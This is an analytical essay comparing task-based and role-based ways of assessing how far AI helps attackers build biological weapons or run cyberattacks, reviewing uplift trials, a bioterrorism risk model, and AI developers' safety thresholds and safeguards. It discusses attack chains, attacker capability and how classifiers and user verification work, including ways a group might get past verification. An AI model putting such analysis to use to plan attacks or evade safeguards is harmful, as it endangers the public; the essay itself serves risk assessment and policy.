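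A test of the hardest step alone can overstate uplift even more. A group that succeeds at the hardest of 20 steps 10% of the time, and at each of the others 95% of the time, would succeed overall in about 4% of its attempts. AI that raised its success at the hardest step to 90% would raise its overall success to 34%. With the same improvement at the hardest step, a second group that manages each of the other steps only 70% of the time would go from about one success in 9,000 attempts to one in 1,000. Both groups would improve ninefold on the test, but the second would still almost always fail at the whole task.

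Task tests can also understate uplift when every task is easy but the organisation lacks people. Suppose a gang of blackmailers has stolen two million emails and wants to find the few hundred that could embarrass somebody. Almost anyone could judge an email in half a minute, but reading them all would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. In an uplift trial, people with and without AI might each sort a sample of 50 emails almost perfectly, so the measured uplift would be close to zero. But with AI, the gang could search the whole collection without recruiting any readers. Counting emails sorted per hour would show the difference in speed, but it wouldn't measure the difficulty of finding eight people willing to spend a year on blackmail.

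A role-based assessment can make the opposite error and miss uplift that doesn't reduce the number of staff needed. If a laboratory of 200 people is stuck on one problem that none of them can solve, AI that solves it may leave the residual-staff figure at 200, even though the laboratory has gone from certain failure to possible success. Testing the AI on that problem would have revealed the change. To judge which error is more likely, an analyst could ask how much the organisation would gain from one more expert, and how much from fifty more ordinary members.

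### Tacit knowledge and management

Both methods have trouble with tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and contact with others and that written instructions do not fully convey. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that this knowledge has been a greater obstacle to weapons programmes than access to information or technology.

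One of her examples is a Soviet plant that had to produce a biological weapon designed at another institute. The plant received extensive protocols and samples, but production took five years. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three additional years of testing.

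Some of the missing knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know that they have it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also describes communal knowledge, which a team builds together and no member holds in full, and knowledge embedded in how an organisation works. Communal knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. In a role-based assessment, an analyst who goes through the staff list person by person will miss a skill that belongs to the whole team, and a test of a single task will miss it too.

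In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that leading virologists at a new Soviet facility spent about five years learning weapons-specific skills, even with help from an established programme. American veterans told her that they had needed around two decades to know enough about the agents they worked with. She also asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could do the same work. They first said it would be easy, but when she had them go through the process stage by stage, they kept naming more skills and people that a group would need. One Russian scientist eventually conceded that it was not so simple. This suggests that an expert's overall impression of a threat can change when someone asks who would do each part.

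Management matters as well. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discuss Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, which blames rigid planning, political interference and secrecy for a Soviet tendency to follow "correct" procedures and even fake results. The American programme suffered from poor coordination and repeated reorganisations. But Eden and colleagues note that the Soviet Union still produced biological agents in very large quantities. Gaps in tacit knowledge and bad management delayed the Soviet programme, but the state had enough time, money and people to overcome them. The historical evidence is also thin, since it comes from a few secret programmes, all older than today's AI.

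The main reply is that AI could convey some of this tacit knowledge. An AI adviser that answers questions at any hour and looks at photographs of what went wrong is much more like a colleague than a manual is. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that beginners cannot tell when such advice is mistaken, that even perfect instructions do not give them practical skill, and that people working side by side come to put only one form of tacit knowledge into words. Her argument is strongest for communal knowledge and weaker for personal skill, because beginners routinely improve with coaching and a coach can correct a mistake without putting everything into words. Laboratory trials have begun to test how far AI coaching works.

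Automated laboratories might bypass some tacit knowledge instead of conveying it, since a machine that repeats the same movement does not need a technician's manual skill. Industry has often removed the need for a human skill by changing the task. Frey and Osborne mention a warehouse-robot company that solved navigation by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. They also quote Eli Whitney, a pioneer of interchangeable parts, who wanted to substitute "correct and effective operations of machinery for the skill of the artist". However, somebody still has to install, adapt and repair the machines, and the Soviet plant Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes had most trouble with this kind of local adaptation.

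Replacing skill with machinery has also tended to require more organisation. Frey and Osborne cite a nineteenth-century US government report in which two craftsmen needed 118 hours of labour to make a plough by hand. A mechanised factory needed 3.75 hours, but it employed 52 workers on 97 separate tasks. AI could perhaps fill some of the additional roles and do part of the coordination. It could also keep records that would otherwise be lost when a specialist leaves. Secrecy limits this, because a leader who keeps teams apart for fear of leaks has the same reason to stop an AI system from passing knowledge between them.

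## What have task-based assessments found?

AI models now answer hard questions about laboratory biology better than most experts. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI did not complete significantly more of the work than beginners with only the internet. That trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones make fewer of the mistakes that held the beginners back.

### Dividing an attack into steps

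Most task-based assessments start from an attack chain, a list of the steps an attacker must complete. For a biological weapon, these are broadly choosing a weapon and a target, obtaining materials, producing the weapon and delivering it, while avoiding detection throughout. The analyst estimates the chance of completing each step, given success in the earlier ones, and multiplies these chances.

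Assessors tend to test the hardest step of an attack, because that is where AI could add most. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an attacker without AI has an 80% chance of completing the first, 10% the second and 50% the third. The attacker would complete the whole attack 4% of the time. AI that made the first step certain would raise this only to 5%, since that step had little room to improve. AI that raised the second step from 10% to 40% would raise the total to 16%.

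Expected harm also depends on how many attackers there are, how often each one tries and how much damage a successful attack does. Experiments rarely measure any of these, so analysts take them from historical records or ask experts.

### Tests with questions

The cheapest way to test a step is to ask a model questions about it. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), which asks about practical problems in virology. For each question, test-takers must pick out all the true statements from a list. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, outscored 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

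A model's score does not measure what a beginner could do with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 novices and eight sets of computer-based problems, including the virology test. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding task with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

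Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with an expert score, although those experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Despite the 4.16 multiplier, novices with AI still got most answers wrong, as their accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post. Those percentages give a ratio of 3.4, so the published multiplier presumably comes from a statistical adjustment. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

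### Planning trials

In a planning trial, participants write a plan for an attack and experts grade it, but nobody carries it out. RAND gave 15 teams either the internet alone or the internet plus a model from summer 2023, and found no significant difference in how workable their biological attack plans were. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Zhang and colleagues report that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter protections. They also point out that earlier uplift trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants, and in groups that small one or two unusually able people can change the ratio of scores considerably.

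*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which Amazon ran with more than 500 novices. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some participants planned with an unreleased model from the start, while others used only a search engine. On a second day, about half of the search-engine group revised their plans with the model. This made it possible to measure how much the model helped with writing a plan and, separately, with improving one. The experts who graded the plans did not know which plans involved AI.

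Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if the rise in a score was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans qualified, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced PhD-level teacher in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field. Expert-quality advice therefore didn't reliably lead to better plans than a search engine did. The strict standard reduces false alarms, but it could miss a model that helps a lot with new plans and little with existing ones. Amazon added safeguards after the trial, and the model stayed below the threshold in a retest.

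Some recent trials have no group working without AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a planning trial that compared the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, another developer's model. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. Its design suits a developer who wants to know whether a release would give attackers something they can't already get.

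METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) applies the same design to AI research. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave people eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Comparisons like this will probably become more common as it gets harder to find people who work without AI. Because their baseline moves, they can hide the total uplift.

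### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and all with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus, though not a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They registered the main measure of success in advance, and the staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

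Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining these results, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

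The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

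### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

The virology test compares a model with experts, whereas the laboratory trial compares beginners with other beginners. A model can beat nearly every virologist at answering questions and still be little help to a student who already has the internet, especially if the student doesn't know what to ask. Experts write the test questions in technical terms and include the relevant details, but the beginners in the laboratory had to notice that something was wrong, describe it and judge whether the answer made sense.

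Hong and colleagues found signs of this difficulty. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements. Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because professional researchers, who use AI heavily, also get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall covers in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

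A November 2026 reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), suggests that bad advice was part of the problem, although many commentators had taken the trial as proof that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. The reanalysis examined participants' notebooks and chat records for a task that involved assembling DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, so the manual work looked like the main barrier. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the manual stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

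The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to choose, even though this is desk work, where AI ought to be most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, but the size of the increase is hard to predict. The 29 people who got the planning right may also have been the most careful workers, and the others might have failed at the bench even with good advice.

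### From test results to the risk of an attack

Even a clear laboratory result would not show how much more likely an attack had become. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research institute GovAI, proposes a way to estimate this. It considers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Its model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make the virus, the effect of policing and other defences, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti based the values on case studies, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews.

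The AI scenario is hypothetical. It assumes that a randomised trial has shown AI enabling an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also assumes that AI can help people write attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. The main assumptions that change are these:

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | People with a STEM bachelor's degree | Others |
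|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make it with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year without AI, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try each year with AI, per million | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

On these assumptions, the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the report. Their median estimates of the chance were a little lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. All of them were very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI.

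In Righetti's model, the number of people able to carry out such an attack grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Before allowing for defences, the figures in the table imply that PhDs make up about half of the capable people who try each year without AI, but only about a tenth with it. The result therefore depends heavily on how often people without specialist training would attempt mass murder if they could, which tests of an AI model cannot measure.

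The laboratory trial did not show the gain that Righetti's scenario requires, since slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. But the trial did not quite rule out that gain. The top of the confidence interval for the main result is 2.6 times the internet group's 6.6% success rate, or about 17%, which would be a gain of ten percentage points. The trial also set a lower standard for success, because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some of the work.

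Other forecasters expect laboratory skill to matter less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Human-caused outbreaks include more than attacks by lone individuals, so much of the risk may not depend on what beginners can do.

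### Cyberattacks by different kinds of attacker

For cyberattacks, the closest equivalent to Righetti's model is the December 2025 study by Murray and colleagues, whose nine models span all five of RAND's operational capacity tiers. They linked each step of an attack to either Cybench, an AI test with 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, or BountyBench, an AI test with 40 real software vulnerabilities. The estimators judged, for example, how likely a ransomware gang would be to break into a company if the gang's AI could solve a particular puzzle and every easier one.

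Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied most of the estimates by playing five simulated experts with different professional backgrounds. Human experts also assessed ransomware attacks on small companies, and their probabilities differed from the simulated experts' by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. The size of the increases in the other eight models is therefore very unreliable.

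With the AI of autumn 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It fell in the other two, which covered espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder the attackers. Part of the fall was probably an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the very high values that had pulled up the average.

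Murray and colleagues found no clear correlation between an attacker's tier and the uplift in either risk or the chance of success. This counts against any simple rule that AI helps the weakest attackers most, or the strongest. But it is weak evidence that an attacker's capability makes no difference. The lowest and highest tiers have one model each, and the tiers also differ in their targets and methods, so comparing amateur phishing with state espionage can't isolate the effect of capability. The team also left out attacks where they expected AI to make little difference. Neither test measures persuasion, which phishing depends on, so the estimate for phishing, the largest increase in the study, is extrapolated from hacking puzzles.

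The study includes the volume of attacks, which most trials omit. The number of attacks rose most for phishing and for data theft by individual professionals. However, the number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of change in any model. The simulated experts explained that more attempts would increase the risk of arrest and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them. A hacking puzzle does not test these organisational limits.

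### Time, teams and volume

The main strength of uplift trials is the control group. In the laboratory trial, 69% of the AI group succeeded at the cell-growing task, but so did 55% of the internet group, so most of those who succeeded with AI would probably have managed anyway. Experts had expected the task to be hard to learn without a mentor, so with no control group, the AI group's result would have looked like striking evidence of what AI can teach. A staffing estimate has no such check unless the analyst can find a similar organisation that works without AI.

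But the trials are short, and their participants mostly work alone. Even the laboratory trial, which was unusually long, gave each person only 156 hours. The Soviet plant that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes needed five years, even with state support. Active Site blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Amazon's chemical, biological and radiological scenarios each involved a lone attacker with $7,500. These restrictions make the results easier to interpret, but they exclude recruitment, division of labour and handovers between people.

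*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that organised groups can do more with the same information because they pool skills and equipment. It recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user and warns against directly comparing figures from written tests with those from laboratories. A result for novices is a poor guide to uplift for a group that already includes a trained biologist, so some developers also run exercises with teams of experts.

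Researchers could assign whole teams to work with or without AI, as RAND did, but this gives them fewer results to compare. If Active Site had put its 153 participants into teams of five, it would have had about 30 results instead of 153. A trial measuring the volume of work would be easier, because researchers could give everyone the same repetitive task and count how much they finish. That would show how much labour AI saves, but not whether a criminal group could have recruited people to do that work.

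### The case for harder tests

A test loses much of its value once every new model passes it. Amazon, for example, set a threshold for expert-level instruction at 10% of sampled conversations. The model passed this threshold in all four fields, including the three where it gave no material uplift, so the threshold could not be used to identify the field that needed attention. Cyber tests have also become easier for models. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by autumn 2025. An easy test can still provide reassurance about a weak model that fails it, but a pass is little indication of how dangerous a strong model is.

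Newer tests come closer to the decisions researchers make in practice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked AI agents what to do next. In September 2026 the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The scores are imprecise because there were only 20 tasks. The grading is also based on what each laboratory decided, and another choice might have been just as sensible.

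In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks. OpenAI was concerned that older tests use tidy charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations.

Harder questions still cannot replace trials with people, and such trials do not necessarily cost more than question sets. In a note on lessons from the laboratory trial, METR (2026) gives the trial's cost as $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions unrelated to LabBench. Time is a greater problem than cost. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and its results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last participant left the laboratory.

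## Which AI safety frameworks set thresholds by role?

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds in advance and call for stronger protections when a model reaches them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described at least one of these thresholds in terms of staff whom AI could replace or supplement. They have done so mainly for AI research, but since May 2026 Anthropic has also defined one of its weapons thresholds by the experts AI could replace.

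### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it. This wording is task-based, because it depends on whether AI helps the attackers to complete the whole project. The model could do this as a tutor, a planner or a very good search engine.

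CB-2 concerns novel weapons and more capable attackers. Its predecessor, which Anthropic added in March 2025, covered substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes. In version 3.0 of the policy (February 2026), Anthropic changed this to significant help for threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Both earlier thresholds were task-based. Since version 3.3 (May 2026), a model reaches CB-2 only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. The model would have to enable a well-resourced team to design and deploy a new weapon that would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist.

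In version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, footnotes explain the main terms:

- A well-resourced team is, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and the support of people who recently earned PhDs from leading universities. AI therefore doesn't have to supply ordinary scientific competence, because the team already has it.
- The specialists are "a small number" of people, for example hundreds worldwide. Replacing a skill that tens of thousands of scientists share would not count.
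- The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. With a moving baseline, the threshold would get harder to reach as each release made more experts unnecessary.
- The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Version 3.0 required damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, so this part of the threshold has become easier to meet.

The wording is unclear about whether the threshold is met if a project needs several specialists and AI can replace only one of them. The team would have fewer specialists to recruit, but it still could not finish the weapon without the others.

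CB-2 is also much narrower than a full role-based assessment. AI that did the work of thirty technicians, translators and administrators might greatly expand what a weapons programme could attempt, but it would not reach CB-2, because none of those people is a world-leading specialist. Although the threshold describes a role, it covers only the hardest one, much as a task-based assessment focuses on the hardest step.

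### From one junior researcher to the whole research staff

In March 2025, Anthropic split its earlier threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower, entry-level threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that threshold. The new version rewrote the whole policy and introduced regular reports on the risk of misaligned AI, which do not depend on whether a model can replace a junior researcher. Still, the change removed an early signal, and Anthropic accepts in the current text that adding earlier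 or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

Version 3.4 has two triggers, and meeting either is enough. The first is met if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for the company's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $200 million a year, AI that did all their work for $1 billion would qualify. This is the most demanding form of role substitution, because a single role that AI cannot fill keeps the trigger from being met. AI that replaced 95% of the researchers would not meet it, even if the remaining 5% then achieved far more than the whole department used to.

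METR (2026) made a similar objection in its review of the research section of Anthropic's February risk report, arguing that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also criticised the evidence, which included a survey of staff who used the model. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers.

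The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a newer source of evidence, Anthropic's test of whether a model can find the root cause of research problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic treats a score of 85% as roughly the level of a model that could replace research staff. The evidence for a role-based threshold therefore comes partly from a task-based test, which leaves out parts of the job such as deciding which problems are worth solving.

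The second trigger is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, two years of this progress would happen in one, giving an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement.

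Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough. If computing power still grows only threefold because chips and power stations take time to build, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year.

Anthropic's trigger requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible main cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. In July 2026, after some confusion, Anthropic clarified that the trigger is not met if progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI and AI only restores that pace, even though AI has doubled the rate.

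This trigger measures a result rather than the work that AI does, so it is neither role-based nor task-based. It can detect the acceleration that METR was concerned about, even if no researcher loses their job. But the cause is hard to establish, because companies also hire more people and buy more computers as AI improves. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic treats the doubling as a possible early warning of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold improvement in one year.

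The trigger also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a November 2026 share filing that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected future models. The announcement came a day after the date of a document in which Anthropic judged that its newest released model had not met it. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's direction and the second a single model. However, the policy defines "highly capable" models as those that cross this threshold, and some of its duties apply to such models. One duty is a full outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and omits important information. The wording leaves it unclear whether the announcement alone is enough to require that review.

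### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without people. These thresholds are based on tasks, although a model that met the last condition would clearly also replace some staff.

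OpenAI defines its thresholds for AI research partly by role. A model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This describes assistance to researchers rather than substitution for them. The Critical level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second condition measures a result, as Anthropic's doubling does, but is a much higher threshold.

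The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows a similar division. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale. One of its thresholds for AI research is role-based and requires that AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. This is stricter on cost than Anthropic's first trigger, which allows a factor of five. Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated progress.

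| Threshold | What AI must do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic training to make and use a known weapon | Task |
| Anthropic, CB-2 before May 2026 | Significantly help more capable actors with a novel weapon | Task |
| Anthropic, CB-2 since May 2026 | Replace a scarce specialist whom a team would have to recruit | Role |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all research scientists and engineers | Role |
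| Anthropic, AI research (alternative) | Double the rate of AI progress | Result |
| OpenAI, weapons, High | Help novices to create known threats | Task |
| OpenAI, AI research, High | Match the effect of giving each researcher a skilled engineer | Role (assistance) |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Give uplift to actors with low to medium resources | Task |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Automate the work of any AI research team | Role |

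OpenAI also uses roles to describe its goals, announcing in October 2025 that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI met the first goal. An intern normally works on assigned problems under supervision, so this goal is probably easier to reach than Anthropic's old threshold, which required AI to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Both describe junior research staff, but Anthropic treated such a capability as a reason for more safeguards, while OpenAI announced it as a target. A job title alone therefore doesn't determine what should happen when AI can do the job.

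Companies may describe AI research by role because they know their own staff. Anthropic can list its researchers, their duties and their salaries, but it can only guess at the staff of a secret weapons programme.

### Is the new CB-2 a clarification?

Anthropic describes the change to CB-2 as a clarification of what the threshold had always meant. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.8. In that document, Anthropic argues that its reasons for placing earlier models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might disagree.

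The February risk report, in which Anthropic applied the old wording to Claude Opus 4.6, gives Anthropic's account some support. Experts who had spent two days with the model generally found it a useful "force multiplier" that made research faster and broader. On one set of creative biology questions it scored 0.60, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. But it did not consistently produce new ideas, and it was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model could not significantly help the actors in question. An assistant who made a team's research faster and broader would normally count as a significant help, so Anthropic seems to have already been comparing the model with a leading specialist.

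The two texts still cover different cases, and by August the difference mattered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new CB-2. They may not have met the old one either, since it required weapons far worse than COVID-19. But significant help was the core of the old test, and it is not enough to meet the new one. The new wording therefore excludes cases that the old one could have covered, though "clarification" may be a fair description of Anthropic's intention.

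Mowshowitz considers expert replacement a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. Making a project much easier matters even if the group could have managed without AI. A group may also be held back by only one or two specific problems, which AI could solve without replacing a specialist. Looking only at replacement most clearly misses organisations that already employ the experts. If a state laboratory has two of the world's few hundred specialists and AI lets them test ten times as many ideas, the laboratory gains a great deal without replacing either of them.

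The old wording, "significantly help", could describe almost any good scientific tool, so two assessors could disagree about it indefinitely. The new wording has the advantage of a more definite test, whether a team still needs to recruit a particular kind of expert, and it focuses on the obstacle that Anthropic thinks matters most.

Thresholds based on roles are hard to test, however. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that this model falls short of CB-2, but criticises how much the decision depended on a few people's judgement. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The review also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check the result. It estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look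 weaker than it is. Relying on judgement will be hard to avoid, since few people know a world-leading specialist's work well enough to recognise an adequate replacement.

### Warning levels below the threshold

A developer cannot ethically test whether its model enables a team to build and deploy a new biological weapon, so it has to rely on indirect evidence. As a result, even assessors acting in good faith can more easily conclude that a model is below CB-2 than above it. They need convincing evidence about the whole process to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but one missing or uncertain part is enough to conclude that it hasn't.

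One proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add intermediate warning levels based on bottlenecks. The developer would divide the process into parts and decide in advance what result in each part would trigger extra protection. It might measure how much faster people finish a part with AI, or how often an expert has to correct the model. Strong evidence about one part would be a reason to act, and a developer that did not act would have to explain why.

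Anthropic already adds protections before a model reaches CB-2. When it launched Claude Fable 5, which it placed below the threshold, it blocked almost all biology questions. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to add protections when a model is obviously risky but technically below a threshold, and to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Each decision may be sensible, but outsiders can't predict it. Warning levels would commit companies in advance to some of the decisions they now make case by case.

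The proposal does not specify the levels, and choosing them would be difficult. Amazon's model passed the company's threshold for expert-level instruction in all four fields, which shows how a badly chosen level can produce warnings everywhere. Levels based on bottlenecks would still miss the thirty technicians and administrators, unless the assessor counted a shortage of ordinary staff as a bottleneck.

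### What each framing implies for safeguards

Task-based thresholds suit safeguards that examine what a user asks for. If the danger lies in a recognisable step, a developer can train the model to refuse to help with it and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block such requests. Anthropic's protections for CB-1 rely heavily on classifiers.

This is difficult even for biology, because dangerous and useful requests overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the organism they want to protect people from. After launching Fable 5 with very broad restrictions, Anthropic refined the classifier so that it interrupted about 85% fewer biology questions. Requests in areas such as virology and toxicology still go to a less capable model.

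Replacing an expert involves a much wider range of work than carrying out one dangerous step. As of February, Anthropic had not extended its strictest protections to everything that might help a team develop novel weapons, because doing so could seriously slow beneficial research. It was not sure that any way of reducing the risk to a very low level would benefit society overall. Its current plan for CB-2 is to extend protections to more uses, covering the most likely routes to harm, and to advise governments on detecting and responding to such threats.

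Another response is to check who the user is. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life sciences professionals access to several models with looser restrictions on biology. A request that the classifier would block for an anonymous user can go through for a verified researcher. This works only if the checks are good, and a determined organisation may be able to recruit someone who passes them.

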